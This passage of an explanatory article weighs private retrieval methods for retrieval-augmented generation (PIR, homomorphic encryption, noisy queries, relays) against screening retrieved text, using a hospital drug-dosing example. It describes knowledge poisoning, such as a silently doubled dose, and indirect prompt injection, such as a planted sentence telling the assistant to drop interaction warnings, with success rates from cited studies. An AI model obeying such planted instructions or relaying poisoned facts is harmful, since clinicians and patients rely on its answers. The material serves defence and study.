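# Query privacy versus inspection of retrieved content in retrieval-augmented generation

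## Why would anyone hide a retrieval query, and why would anyone inspect the result?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store when a question is asked, and a language model uses them to answer. The store can be updated after the model is trained, and it can hold specialist material that was not in the training data. It often belongs to an outside party, which receives information with each question and supplies the text on which the answer is based.

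Retrieval-augmented generation raises two security concerns. The question may be confidential, so the user may want to hide it from whoever runs the store. The retrieved text may be false or hostile, so someone may want to inspect it before it reaches the model. Cryptography can address the first concern well, but it does so by keeping the store's operator from knowing which text it delivered, and the operator is one of the parties best equipped to notice a problem with that text.

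### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital runs a language model on its own machines as an assistant that answers clinicians' questions. The assistant searches a medical reference of 300,000 passages hosted by an outside publisher. The publisher is the provider, which stores the documents and answers retrieval requests. The hospital is the client, which forms the query, receives the passages and passes them to the model. A clinician wants to know the highest safe dose of a blood thinner for a patient on dialysis who is also taking an antifungal drug.

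Long before the clinician typed that request, the provider cut its documents into passages and ran each one through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real medical systems are built the same way. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, turned 1,343 drug monographs from a US government reference into 8,759 indexed segments. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* split 123 textbooks and guidelines into pieces of at most 500 tokens (words or fragments of words), with neighboring pieces overlapping by 20 percent.

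*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens when the question arrives into query, retrieval and action. First, the same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers. Then the system compares that list with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their magnitudes and runs from −1 to 1. The system ranks the passages by score and returns the top few, commonly five or ten. Finally, the assistant pastes those passages and the clinician's question into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes, and the model answers.

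The provider has to read the question if it computes the embedding itself. If the hospital computes the embedding instead, the provider receives only a list of numbers (1,536 of them for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small), which may seem safe to hand over.

### What the provider learns

Text embeddings are not a very safe way to hide a query. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method that recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. One model guesses the text from the target embedding, and the attacker embeds that guess. A second model then uses the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to write a better guess. This second step repeats, with each new guess embedded in turn, until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target.

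Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran the attack against newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. From text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 percent of 800 health-related prompts word for word, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces, compared with 24.5 percent of general instructions. They recovered 31.6 percent of the health prompts from Mistral's embedding. Training the two attack models for the OpenAI embedding took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, which a company could easily afford.

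The health figure needs some care. Elaasar and Lopes picked the prompts by keyword from a public collection, and they suggest that stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have made the prompts easier to reconstruct. They tested no clinical notes and did not measure how often the imperfect reconstructions preserved names or numbers. But a clinician's query is much more like a short health prompt than a clinical note, and an outsider can learn a lot from an imperfect reconstruction that gets the drug and condition right.

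An attacker also needs access to either the embedding model or a set of leaked text-embedding pairs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published methods and lists none that works without one of these. This requirement gives some protection against a thief who has stolen a file of vectors, but none against the provider, which holds 300,000 text-embedding pairs and must use the same embedding model for its index as the client uses for the query. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings is not a dependable defense either. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that still works under such noise and needs no specially trained model for each embedding.

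Even if the hospital hid the embedding from the provider, the provider would still see which passages it sent. If those passages cover the blood thinner, dialysis and antifungal interactions, they reveal the clinician's question almost as plainly as its words would. The access pattern is the record of which stored items a request touches. Full query privacy therefore means that the provider learns neither the query nor which passages the client fetched.

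How much a hospital should care about hiding its queries depends on what it asks and how many queries it sends. One query about a common drug reveals little. A query about a rare disease from a hospital in a small town may point to a single patient, and a year of queries amounts to a description of the hospital's caseload. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, finance and law among the fields where letting a central service see queries, retrieved passages or their numerical representations creates privacy and compliance problems.

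### What a passage can do to the model

The risk in the other direction comes from contributors, meaning anyone who can add or change text in the store. For the medical reference, that includes staff editors, outside specialists, any feeds the publisher imports, and an attacker who has stolen an editor's password. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) assumes in its threat model that the operator of a RAG system controls the search software and the model's instructions but cannot vouch for everything that enters the corpus.

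Suppose someone alters one of the 300,000 passages, doubling the maximum dose of the blood thinner for dialysis patients. Text that an attacker plants to mislead or instruct the model is called a payload, and here the payload is a single number that doesn't look malicious. The altered radiology reports in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) look just as ordinary. One original report found no acute heart or lung problem and a heart of normal size, while the altered version describes a "mild cardiopulmonary process" and a slightly enlarged heart. A radiologist who had the image would notice the error, but the text alone gives a reader no reason to suspect it.

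In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested how often a single false passage changes a model's answer. For each of 921 questions, Korn planted one passage supporting a wrong answer in a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, using GPT-5-mini as the model. In an ordinary RAG system, a plainly written false passage led the model to give the wrong answer instead of the right one 32.8 percent of the time. The search retrieved that passage for about 61.5 percent of the questions, and when it did, the success rate was 52.1 percent. A passage optimized both to be retrieved and to discredit conflicting sources succeeded 83.0 percent of the time. Korn kept only questions for which correct evidence already ranked among the top ten results, so when the model gave the wrong answer, it usually had true passages alongside the false one.

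The attacks' success depended heavily on system design. An agent that could search repeatedly and look for corroboration was misled by the plain falsehood on 11.4 percent of questions and by the optimized one on 45.9 percent. A design that read about 2,600 passages per question, instead of ten, reduced the optimized attack's success rate to 27.0 percent. Both designs resist the attacks at least partly by reading more of the corpus, which matters when every fetch has to be private.

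Using a more capable model does not guarantee safety. Zhurekbay and colleagues tried the same kind of optimized passage on GPT-5.5 and recorded success rates of 69 to 91 percent across three sets of questions. They counted a response as a success if it contained the false answer, even if it rejected that answer, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave models a mix of helpful and misleading health documents. Adversarial documents badly damaged the answers, but the models could still answer well when sound evidence was also present. Whether the hospital would benefit depends on whether its reference work states the same fact in more than one place. The web has many pages on any popular health question, but an edited reference work may state a particular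 maximum dose only once. If someone alters that passage, the other four passages that the search returns will not contradict it.

The second kind of harm is indirect prompt injection, in which retrieved content carries an instruction to the model. The attacker might leave the dose unchanged but add a sentence telling the assistant to omit all interaction warnings from its answer. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, trace the weakness to how language models take input. The operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents all arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model has no built-in mechanism for separating instructions from reference material. One planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that examines only what users type will not catch it.

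*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest recent measurement, a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent. An attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent across the models. The rules favored attackers, who could watch the whole conversation, and the targets were agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An assistant that only answers questions gives an attacker fewer harmful actions to trigger. The results would apply more closely to the hospital's assistant if it could also draft prescriptions.

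An instruction must also be retrieved before it can affect the model. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary planted instructions were never retrieved for natural questions in any of 11 test collections, because genuine documents always matched the question better. Instructions accompanied by a short piece of text optimized for the search were retrieved nearly every time. Once an instruction is retrieved, the model still has to follow it. *SearchInject* (2026) got all 104 planted instructions into the top five results but confirmed no hijack on either of the two small models it tested. Those models answered only 38 to 52 percent of ordinary questions correctly, so they may have been too weak to follow the instructions.

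These obstacles shrink when the attacker edits an existing passage instead of adding a new one. A dosing entry with one changed figure is still about the same drug and patients, so its embedding should barely move and the system will keep retrieving it for the same questions. An instruction inserted into the entry would have some of the same advantage. False content is also harder to defend against through training. Developers can make a model a better assistant by training it to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, but training it to ignore the facts in them would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

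Attacks of this kind are no longer confined to research. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user. In November 2026 ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, which warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks on RAG components. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions injected into web pages and clinical notes are often a more pressing risk for hospitals than poisoned training data, at least for tools already in use.

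### The parties, and how far to distrust them

Besides the provider, the client and the contributors, there is a fourth party, the model host, which runs the language model. In the hospital example, the client is also the model host. If a hospital instead rents its model from a cloud company, that company sees the full question and retrieved passages, even if the hospital hid them from the publisher. Sometimes one firm fills nearly every role. The cardiology project mentioned above, for example, ran its document store, embedding model and search on Amazon's services. If the provider also hosts the model, it will see in the model's input whatever a private retrieval protocol hid from it during the search.

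Cryptographers distinguish an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from whatever it sees, from a malicious server, which may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending the wrong passage or altering one before sending it. The basic version of the hospital story needs only an honest-but-curious publisher and one dishonest contributor. The publisher may be curious about the hospital's patients, but it also has strong commercial reasons to catch the altered dose. In the harder version, the publisher itself or an intruder who controls its servers made the change, so the hospital can hardly rely on the publisher's inspection.

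Several tools come up in nearly every attempt to protect both sides. The most direct is private information retrieval (PIR), a protocol for fetching an item from a server without revealing which item it was. Many PIR schemes use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. For instance, the publisher could score an encrypted query against its stored embeddings and return encrypted scores that only the hospital can decrypt. Another tool, a digest, is a short value that commits the provider to one exact version of the corpus, so that changing even one character produces a mismatch.

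A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show, for example, that the passage the hospital holds belongs to the version of the corpus with a given digest. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. It provides attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running inside, so a client can check the program before sending it anything.

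### Who can inspect, and with what information?

With private retrieval, the publisher can still read its own documents. It wrote or licensed the 300,000 passages, stores them in readable form and can go through them whenever it likes. But it cannot tell which passages were sent out, in answer to what question, together with which others, or to whom.

Only some forms of screening (checking passages for payloads before a model uses them) need that connection. A sentence that orders the reader to suppress warnings is suspicious in any context. Inspectors would suspect a doubled dose only if they could compare it with something else, such as last month's version of the entry, the record of who edited it, or another source on the same drug. A passage can also be harmless in general but wrong for this patient, which nobody can judge without seeing the question.

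Research on defenses has focused mostly on the time of the request. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defenses by the stage at which each mainly acts. Of the attacks, 42 plant content in the corpus before retrieval, while four of the defenses act at that stage. Most of the other defenses filter search results, limit what retrieved text can do to the model, or control access to the store. A provider that filters search results has to see them, and query privacy prevents this.

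The information that an inspector would want is therefore split between the publisher and the hospital. The publisher has the old dose, the new dose and the name of the account that changed it, but cannot tell that a clinician is relying on the entry this afternoon. The hospital knows the question and can examine the returned passage in plain text, but the passage shows only the new dose. Unless another source supplies the right dose, the hospital cannot tell that the number was doubled.

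## How does private retrieval work, and who sees what?

A hospital that wants to hide its questions could download the publisher's whole reference work and search it in-house. At 2 kilobytes a passage, 300,000 passages come to about 600 megabytes, and the publisher would learn nothing from later questions. But a publisher that sells access may not want to hand over everything, and the hospital would need an update after every correction. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch a single record with the same secrecy, usually with much less traffic than a full download.

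### Fetching a record without naming it

Benny Chor and colleagues introduced PIR in 1995 with a scheme that needs two servers. Both hold the same records, and their operators must not share what they see. Suppose the servers hold four 4-bit records: record 1 is 0110, record 2 is 1111, record 3 is 0011 and record 4 is 1100. The servers combine records with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. A client that wants record 3 proceeds as follows.

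1. The client tosses a coin for each record and puts the ones that come up heads into a set. Say the set is {1, 4}. The client sends it to server A.
2. The client then switches record 3 into the set, or out of it if it was already there. That gives {1, 3, 4}, which goes to server B.
3. Server A returns 0110 XOR 1100 = 1010. Server B returns 0110 XOR 0011 XOR 1100 = 1001.
4. The client computes 1010 XOR 1001 = 0011, which is record 3. Records 1 and 4 went into both replies and cancel out.

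Neither operator can tell on its own which record the client wanted. Server A's set comes from coin tosses alone. Server B's set is just as random, because reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss. All 16 possible sets are equally likely whichever record the client wants, so no amount of computing power would reveal it. If the two operators compare sets, though, they can see that the client wanted record 3, because only that record differs. The hospital would need two organizations to host the reference work and would have to trust them not to collude.

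Most recent systems use one server and rely on homomorphic encryption instead of a second operator. The client writes its choice as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the wanted position and 0 everywhere else. For record 3 of 4, that is (0, 0, 1, 0). The client encrypts each entry separately with fresh randomness, so the provider can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. Read as binary numbers, the four records are 6, 15, 3 and 12. The provider multiplies each record by the matching encrypted entry and adds the results:

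6·Enc(0) + 15·Enc(0) + 3·Enc(1) + 12·Enc(0) = Enc(3)

The provider has now produced an encryption of record 3, which only the client can open. Real records are longer than one number, so the provider stores them as the columns of a matrix D. If eᵢ is the one-hot vector for record i, the protocol amounts to

D · Enc(eᵢ) = Enc(D · eᵢ) = Enc(column i of D)

The encryption in these schemes usually hides a number behind random error. To encrypt m, the client picks a random vector a and sends it with a·s + e + Δm, where s is the client's secret key, e is a small random error and Δ is a large fixed number. Adding two ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers, and multiplying a ciphertext by a known number multiplies the hidden number too. These operations also increase the error, but as long as it stays well below Δ, the client can recover the result by subtracting the part that depends on s and rounding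 away the error. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) explain in *PIR-RAG* that such schemes have made the provider's multiplication almost as fast as the same arithmetic on unencrypted data, so the main bottleneck is now network traffic.

To limit traffic, the provider can arrange the 300,000 passages in a square grid of about 548 by 548. The client then encrypts a list of 548 entries instead of 300,000. It gets back a full column of 548 passages and keeps one.

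### Why the access log says nothing

If the provider left record 2 out of the sum to save time, any client that wanted record 2 would get a wrong answer. The provider could safely skip the record only if it knew that the client wanted a different one, which the encryption prevents it from knowing. Without preprocessing, a single server therefore has to process every record for every request. The two-server scheme divides this work, with each server reading a random subset that contains half the records on average.

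The publisher can still keep a log. For the question about the blood thinner, it would show the hospital's account, the time, the size of the messages and the range of passages the software read (1 through 300,000). A question about hay fever would produce the same entry. The number of messages can reveal something about the query, for example if the client sends one request per search word, so designers pad every query to a fixed number of requests.

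Preprocessing lets the server answer each query without reading every record. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server first sends the whole public corpus to the client, and the client builds a private store of hints from it. In the four-record example, the client might keep the XOR of records 1 and 3, which is 0101, and a copy of record 4. To retrieve record 3 later, it asks the server for the XOR of records 1 and 4, which is 1010. The client XORs that with record 4 and its stored hint to get record 3, which is 0011. The server has read only two of the four records, and the choice looks random to it.

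In a large store, each hint covers roughly the square root of the total number of records, so the publisher would read about 548 passages per request instead of 300,000. The client can use each hint only once, because repeated sets would let the server link requests.

This kind of PIR shifts the burden to the client. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 100 million vectors, each client of PACMANN, a search system built on it, downloads 59.6 gigabytes at the start, stores 2.9 gigabytes and exchanges another 399 megabytes after every query to keep its hints usable. Correcting a passage also changes every hint that includes it. Because the whole corpus passes through the client's machine, a publisher that objects to handing over a copy will object to this as well.

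### From a question to a record number

PIR fetches a record by its position, but the clinician has a question and doesn't know which passage answers it. An ordinary search engine finds the position by comparing the question with stored passages, using the results so far to choose which passages to compare next. A provider that could watch this search would learn a good deal about the question. Private systems therefore move some of the comparing to the client and have the provider perform the same operations for every query.

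The best-known system for doing this is Tiptoe, which Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues built for web search (*Private Web Search with Tiptoe*). The operator sorts pages into clusters with similar embeddings and publishes each cluster's average embedding, called its centroid. The client downloads the centroids and picks the one nearest to its question. It builds a long vector with one slot per cluster, puts the question's embedding in the chosen slot, fills the others with zeros and encrypts the whole vector. When the server multiplies its matrix of page embeddings by this vector, the zeros remove the contribution of every other cluster. The server returns encrypted similarity scores for the pages in the chosen cluster without learning which cluster it is. The client decrypts the scores and uses PIR to fetch the addresses of the best pages.

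Tiptoe searched 360 million pages on 45 servers in 2.7 seconds per query, and about three quarters of its 57 mebibytes of traffic moved before the user typed anything. Stanford's *PIR 3*, lecture slides made with Tiptoe's developers, acknowledges that the search quality "cannot compete with non-private search". Hua and colleagues attribute this to searching only one cluster, which misses relevant pages in neighboring clusters. Tiptoe also handles concepts such as "knee pain" better than exact strings. This is a drawback for hospitals, because drug names and dose units are closer to exact strings.

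A language model needs the text of the passages, but Tiptoe returns only addresses. PIR-RAG instead returns all the documents in a cluster. The client picks the cluster with the nearest centroid, sends an encrypted vector with a 1 for that cluster and a 0 for every other, and ranks the documents it receives. Wang and colleagues compared PIR-RAG with two other systems they built, using 5,000 documents and NDCG@10, which rates the top ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. PIR-RAG scored 0.799 in 16.84 seconds, a system that walked a graph of similar documents scored 0.901 in 12.99 seconds, and a Tiptoe-style system scored 0.513 in 23.82 seconds. The other two would have needed further private fetches to get the text.

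The weak point is the download size, which grew to 474 megabytes in the scaling tests. Five thousand documents of a few kilobytes each would fit into perhaps 20 megabytes, so a client might do better to download the whole collection. The Tiptoe-style baseline was less private than the original Tiptoe, because its server could see which cluster the client was asking about.

*RAGtime-PIANO* (Januszewicz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the provider do the first comparison as well, but under encryption. The client sends an encrypted embedding, and the provider scores it against the centroids without being able to read the scores. The client then uses PIR twice, first to fetch the embeddings that belong to the best centroids and then to fetch the top documents. The name suggests that the system builds on Piano, a PIR scheme with client preprocessing of the kind described above.

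### Keywords instead of clusters

PILLAR builds on the inverted index, which search engines have long used to list the documents that contain each word. In the faster version of PILLAR, the provider stores these lists in a table with a fixed number of rows, and a public formula assigns each word to a row. Several words share a row, so the provider merges their lists by taking one document from each in turn. It then cuts every row off at the same length. The client uses the formula to find the rows for the words in its query and fetches them by PIR in one padded batch. The rows contain the documents' embeddings, which the client uses to rank the candidates by meaning on its own machine.

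Nguyen and colleagues tested PILLAR on 8.8 million web passages over a simulated long-distance connection. At their fastest settings, PILLAR took 0.098 seconds per query and PACMANN took 0.293 seconds. A slower version of PILLAR, which narrows down the candidates over several rounds, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.318. This is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct passage, so 0.318 corresponds roughly to third place. PACMANN scored 0.266 after 20 round trips. An ordinary search over the embeddings PACMANN used scored about 0.31, so private search can now match ordinary search on this benchmark.

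These times exclude preprocessing, and PILLAR assumes that the corpus is public. Keyword lookup may also miss the right passage if the clinician types "blood thinner" and the passage says only "anticoagulant", in which case the passage never reaches the final ranking.

### Noisy queries

The protocol in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* gives up some secrecy to avoid processing the whole corpus. The client turns its question into a 256-bit code, adds random noise and sends the result unencrypted. The provider finds the few hundred or few thousand passages whose codes are closest and sends them to the client, each encrypted with its own key. The client also sends a precise embedding of the question under homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider score these passages without seeing the scores. The client decrypts the scores and picks the best passages. It then gets their keys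 by oblivious transfer, a protocol that delivers a fixed number of keys without revealing to the sender which ones were chosen. The provider can therefore charge for ten passages, for example, and know that the client can read only ten.

In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, the question is who made the poppies at the Tower of London. The passages closest to the noisy code were about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th on a shortlist of 3,000, and the encrypted scoring moved it up to fifth. With 2,000 candidates from 2.68 million passages, the protection added 0.375 seconds to a pipeline that otherwise took 5.75 seconds, most of it spent writing the answer. Search quality averaged 99.4 percent of an unprotected search's across three collections.

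Differential privacy describes how much the noise hides. For two questions whose codes point in nearly the same direction, the protocol guarantees that

Pr[a given noisy code | question 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the same code | question 2]

With a small ε, the provider can hardly tell the two questions apart. The result above used ε = 64, and e⁶⁴ is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee at that setting rules out almost nothing. Hua and colleagues respond that other deployed systems also use large values, such as 19.61 in the 2020 US census, and that such noise can defeat real attacks even where the formal bound is loose. When they tried to reconstruct text from the codes, the noise reduced how much they recovered, and smaller values of ε reduced it further. At ε = 32, the system needed 10,000 candidates to keep 98 percent of its search quality on two large collections, and a query took 3.9 seconds on a slower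 connection.

Even with strong noise, questions on different topics remain distinguishable because they have to retrieve different documents. The publisher might not learn that the patient is on dialysis and taking an antifungal drug, but it could well learn that someone at this hospital asked about anticoagulants. Its log also records which few thousand passages were shortlisted. Whether that's acceptable probably depends on how sensitive the topics are, so it would probably be a bigger problem for an HIV clinic than for a general hospital.

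### Hiding the documents as well

In all the systems described so far, the provider can read its own documents. Other systems also hide the documents from the host, the user or both, and they differ in who finally reads the retrieved passage.

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the client owns the documents and rents space for them from a cloud company, as a hospital might for its clinical notes. The client encrypts the documents and the search index before uploading them and keeps the key. The company computes similarities between encrypted vectors and returns encrypted results. It can still see which parts of the index each search touches, and in a simulated attack this was enough to recover 34.7 percent of the links in the index. After Li and colleagues added fake searches and rebuilt the index every 1,000 queries, the attack recovered 1.1 percent. The company can't read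 anything it stores, so it can't check the documents for planted text.

*P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed for a data owner who wants to serve outside users through servers that neither the owner nor the users trust. It splits every number x in the documents and the embeddings into two shares, a random r and the difference x − r, and gives one share to each of two servers. A server cannot recover x from one share alone. The user splits the embedding of the question the same way, and the servers jointly compute the similarities without seeing them.

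Sorting a million hidden scores would be slow, so P2RAG finds the top results by repeated halving. The user proposes a similarity threshold, which is also split into shares, and the servers report how many documents pass it. The user raises the threshold if too many pass and lowers it if too few do. Narrowing about a million documents to 16 takes 16 rounds plus a final one. Every question takes the same number of rounds, because stopping early would reveal something about where the question lies in the corpus. The user then fetches the text by PIR and is the only one who reads it. As in the XOR scheme, privacy depends on the two servers not colluding.

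Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that *CoSecRAG*, which also uses two servers, runs up to 99 times faster than P2RAG once a query arrives. It masks the query in a way that avoids the slow joint multiplications and discards irrelevant clusters before picking the top results.

*Pisces* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) protects a provider whose documents are themselves confidential, such as a hospital that lets outsiders query its patient records. The provider holds the corpus in plaintext and works with the user to select the best passages by meaning and by keyword. The selected passages end up encrypted on the provider's server, where a language model that can compute on encrypted data uses them to write the answer. The user sees the answer but not the passages, and the provider doesn't know which passages the model used.

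*GoldenRetriever* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) adds the model host as a separate party and gives it the decryption key. The retrieval server keeps the corpus in plaintext as a table of token numbers and computes an encrypted similarity score for every document. It converts each score into an encrypted mask m, which should be 1 for documents above a threshold and 0 for the rest, and multiplies every token by its document's mask. The server sends the entire masked table to the model host, which decrypts it and sees zeros everywhere except in the selected documents.

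The masks have to be extremely accurate. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, an error of more than about 8 millionths in a mask could turn one word into another. The encrypted arithmetic produces masks that are off by around 0.02, so the server passes each one through the polynomial

f(x) = 35x⁴ − 84x⁵ + 70x⁶ − 20x⁷

which is almost flat near 0 and 1. It reduces an error of 0.02 to about 35 × 0.02⁴, or between 5 and 6 millionths, which is just small enough. All this takes 1,052 seconds for 100 documents. The user must also trust the model host completely, because it reads the passages and its key would open the encrypted query too.

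### What the systems cost

The table gives the main measurements. They come from different machines, networks and collections, so a twofold or threefold difference between rows means little.

| System | Collection tested | Time per query | Traffic per query | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe, by Henzinger and colleagues | 360 million web pages | 2.7 s | 57 MiB | Below ordinary search |
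| PIR-RAG, by Wang and colleagues | 5,000 documents | 16.84 s | Up to 474 MB in scaling tests | NDCG@10 of 0.799 |
| PILLAR, by Nguyen and colleagues | 8.8 million passages | From 0.098 s, after preprocessing | Grows slowly with table size | Mean reciprocal rank up to 0.318 in slower settings |
| Noisy queries, by Hua and colleagues | 2.68 million passages | 0.375 s added | 9.4 MB, measured on a smaller collection | 99.4% of unprotected search |
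| PRAG, by Li and colleagues | 100,000 samples | 1.29 s, or 7.91 s with the client's help | 4.1 MB, or 78.5 MB | Recall of 72.5%, or 74.5% |
| P2RAG, by Ming and colleagues | About 1 million documents | 6.89 s of server time | 16.9 MB for the user, 335.5 MB between servers | Same results as exact search |
| Pisces, by Liang and colleagues | HotpotQA development questions | 20.1 s for search by meaning | 1.76 GB | 79.8% agreement with ordinary search |
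| GoldenRetriever, by Gao and colleagues | 1,000 documents | 4,361 s | Whole table, encrypted | Full recall with two relevant documents |

Some of these times leave out part of the work. P2RAG's figure excludes the time to fetch the final text and to prepare the random values that a trusted party must generate in advance. Tiptoe used 145 core-seconds per query, spread over 45 servers. Liang and colleagues ran Pisces on a single Apple computer. When Hua and colleagues tried it on a million passages, a query didn't finish within 27 minutes, because the first filter let through 85 to 91 percent of the documents.

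Speed is no longer a strong objection to hiding the query when a reference work has 300,000 passages. Several of these systems handle larger collections in a few seconds or less, about as long as a language model takes to write its answer. Speed becomes a serious objection when the retrieved text must stay encrypted until the model reads it. Korn found that models resist false passages better when they read thousands of passages, but that also looks slow here, since a client would have to fetch each one privately.

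### Anonymous relays

A relay needs much less computation. It hides who is asking by passing the client's request to the provider without the client's network address. The provider still receives the question in readable form because an ordinary search engine can't answer a query it doesn't have, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out.

Often the question identifies the person anyway. Nguyen and colleagues cite AOL's 2006 release of search logs, which had numbers in place of names. Reporters identified one woman from her searches. A relay also does little to hide a hospital that has to log in to a paid account. Someone who watches the network can sometimes match the traffic entering a relay with the traffic leaving it. *Lightweb*, by Dauterman and Corrigan-Gibbs, proposed private page fetching for this reason. Their design needs hundreds of core-seconds of computing per page, and they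 compare its cost to the price of a Netflix subscription.

With a relay, the publisher sees both the question and the passages it returns. It can filter the results, and it can notice when an altered dosing entry is suddenly being retrieved often and withdraw it. A hospital that worries more about planted text than about the publisher seeing its questions might reasonably prefer a relay to PIR.

Relays can also be combined with encryption. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024), from researchers at Apple, describes a system in which each client mixes a few fake queries with its real ones and sends them all through an anonymous network. With enough clients, the provider can't tell who sent a query or whether it is real, so it can search only the relevant part of the database. On 3.2 million entries, Wally handled 7 to 28 times as many queries per second as Tiptoe. A specialist reference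 with a few dozen hospital customers might not have enough clients for this privacy protection to work.

Apple has used a similar combination in its Photos app since 2024 to recognize landmarks by checking pictures against an index on its servers. According to Apple, the phone computes an embedding of the part of the picture that may show a landmark, encrypts it, adds fake queries and sends everything through a relay that hides the phone's network address. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the index and returns an encrypted result. This shows that private search by similarity can work on ordinary phones at a very large scale. It doesn't test the other half of the hospital's problem, because Apple controls what goes into the index and the phone gets back the name of a landmark rather than a page of text for a language model to act on.

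### Who reads what

All the private designs here assume an honest-but-curious provider. Only some newer protocols let the client verify the result if the provider is malicious. Designs that run the search inside a trusted execution environment shift trust to the hardware.

The table below assumes the client runs its own language model unless the design specifies otherwise. If the model is rented, its host also belongs in the first and last columns.

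| Family | Who sees the query | Who can read the corpus | Who reads the returned passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Client and provider | Provider | Client and provider |
| Anonymous relay | Client and provider, but the provider doesn't get the client's address | Provider | Client and provider |
| PIR with clusters or keywords (Tiptoe, PIR-RAG, PILLAR, RAGtime-PIANO) | Client | Provider, and also the client where preprocessing streams the corpus | Client |
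| Noisy query with an encrypted shortlist | Client; the provider sees the approximate topic | Provider | Client; the provider knows the shortlist |
| Fake queries from a crowd (Wally) | Client; the provider sees real and fake requests mixed together | Provider | Client |
| Encrypted store owned by the client (PRAG) | Client; the host sees a blurred access pattern | Client | Client |
| Store split between two hosts (P2RAG, CoSecRAG) | Client | Data owner | Client |
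| Encrypted retrieval and generation (Pisces) | Client | Provider | Nobody |
| Encrypted selection for a model host (GoldenRetriever) | Client and model host | Provider | Model host |

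## Which checks does the provider lose when it cannot see the query?

In an ordinary RAG system, the publisher of the medical reference knows which account sent the query, what the user wants to know and which passages the system returns. The publisher can use this information to screen the passages and protect its business. Private retrieval hides some or all of this information, and how much that weakens each check depends on which information it uses.

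### Filtering the returned text

A filter reads the passages a search has selected and removes any that look malicious. It needs the text of the passages, but not necessarily the query. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter looks for hidden instructions in documents, emails, web pages and tool output. Tavily, which provides web search for AI systems, advertises similar screening of its results through a partnership with the security firm Pillar.

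A filter at one stage has limited value. Ahmed and colleagues tested a defense for chatbots that screened the user's input, ranked retrieved text below the operator's rules and checked the model's answer before delivery. The defense reduced the attack success rate from 71.4 to 11.3 percent, while the best single-stage defense left it at 38.6 percent.

Some filters compare the selected passages with one another. *RAGDefender*, the system in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), uses similarities among them to find planted text. In a test with ten adversarial passages for every benign one, it cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 18 percent. A publisher that can't see the selection can still scan its stored documents, as *CleanBase* (2026) does, but it doesn't know which passages will reach the hospital together.

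### Comparing a passage with the question

A provider that has both the passage and the question can check whether they match. The simplest check is a minimum similarity score. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* against six methods of copying a document store through its chatbot. Some methods produced strange queries that matched no document well and scored around 0.2, while natural-sounding attack queries scored around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 mostly weakened the attacks that used strange queries. Thresholds of 0.5 and above stopped nearly every attack but also excluded many relevant passages.

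A score threshold is less effective against planted text, because attackers optimize that text to score well. A second model that reads both the query and the passage might detect that the passage doesn't address the question, but it would miss the doubled dose of blood thinner, because that error is in the relevant entry.

### Noticing passages that turn up too often

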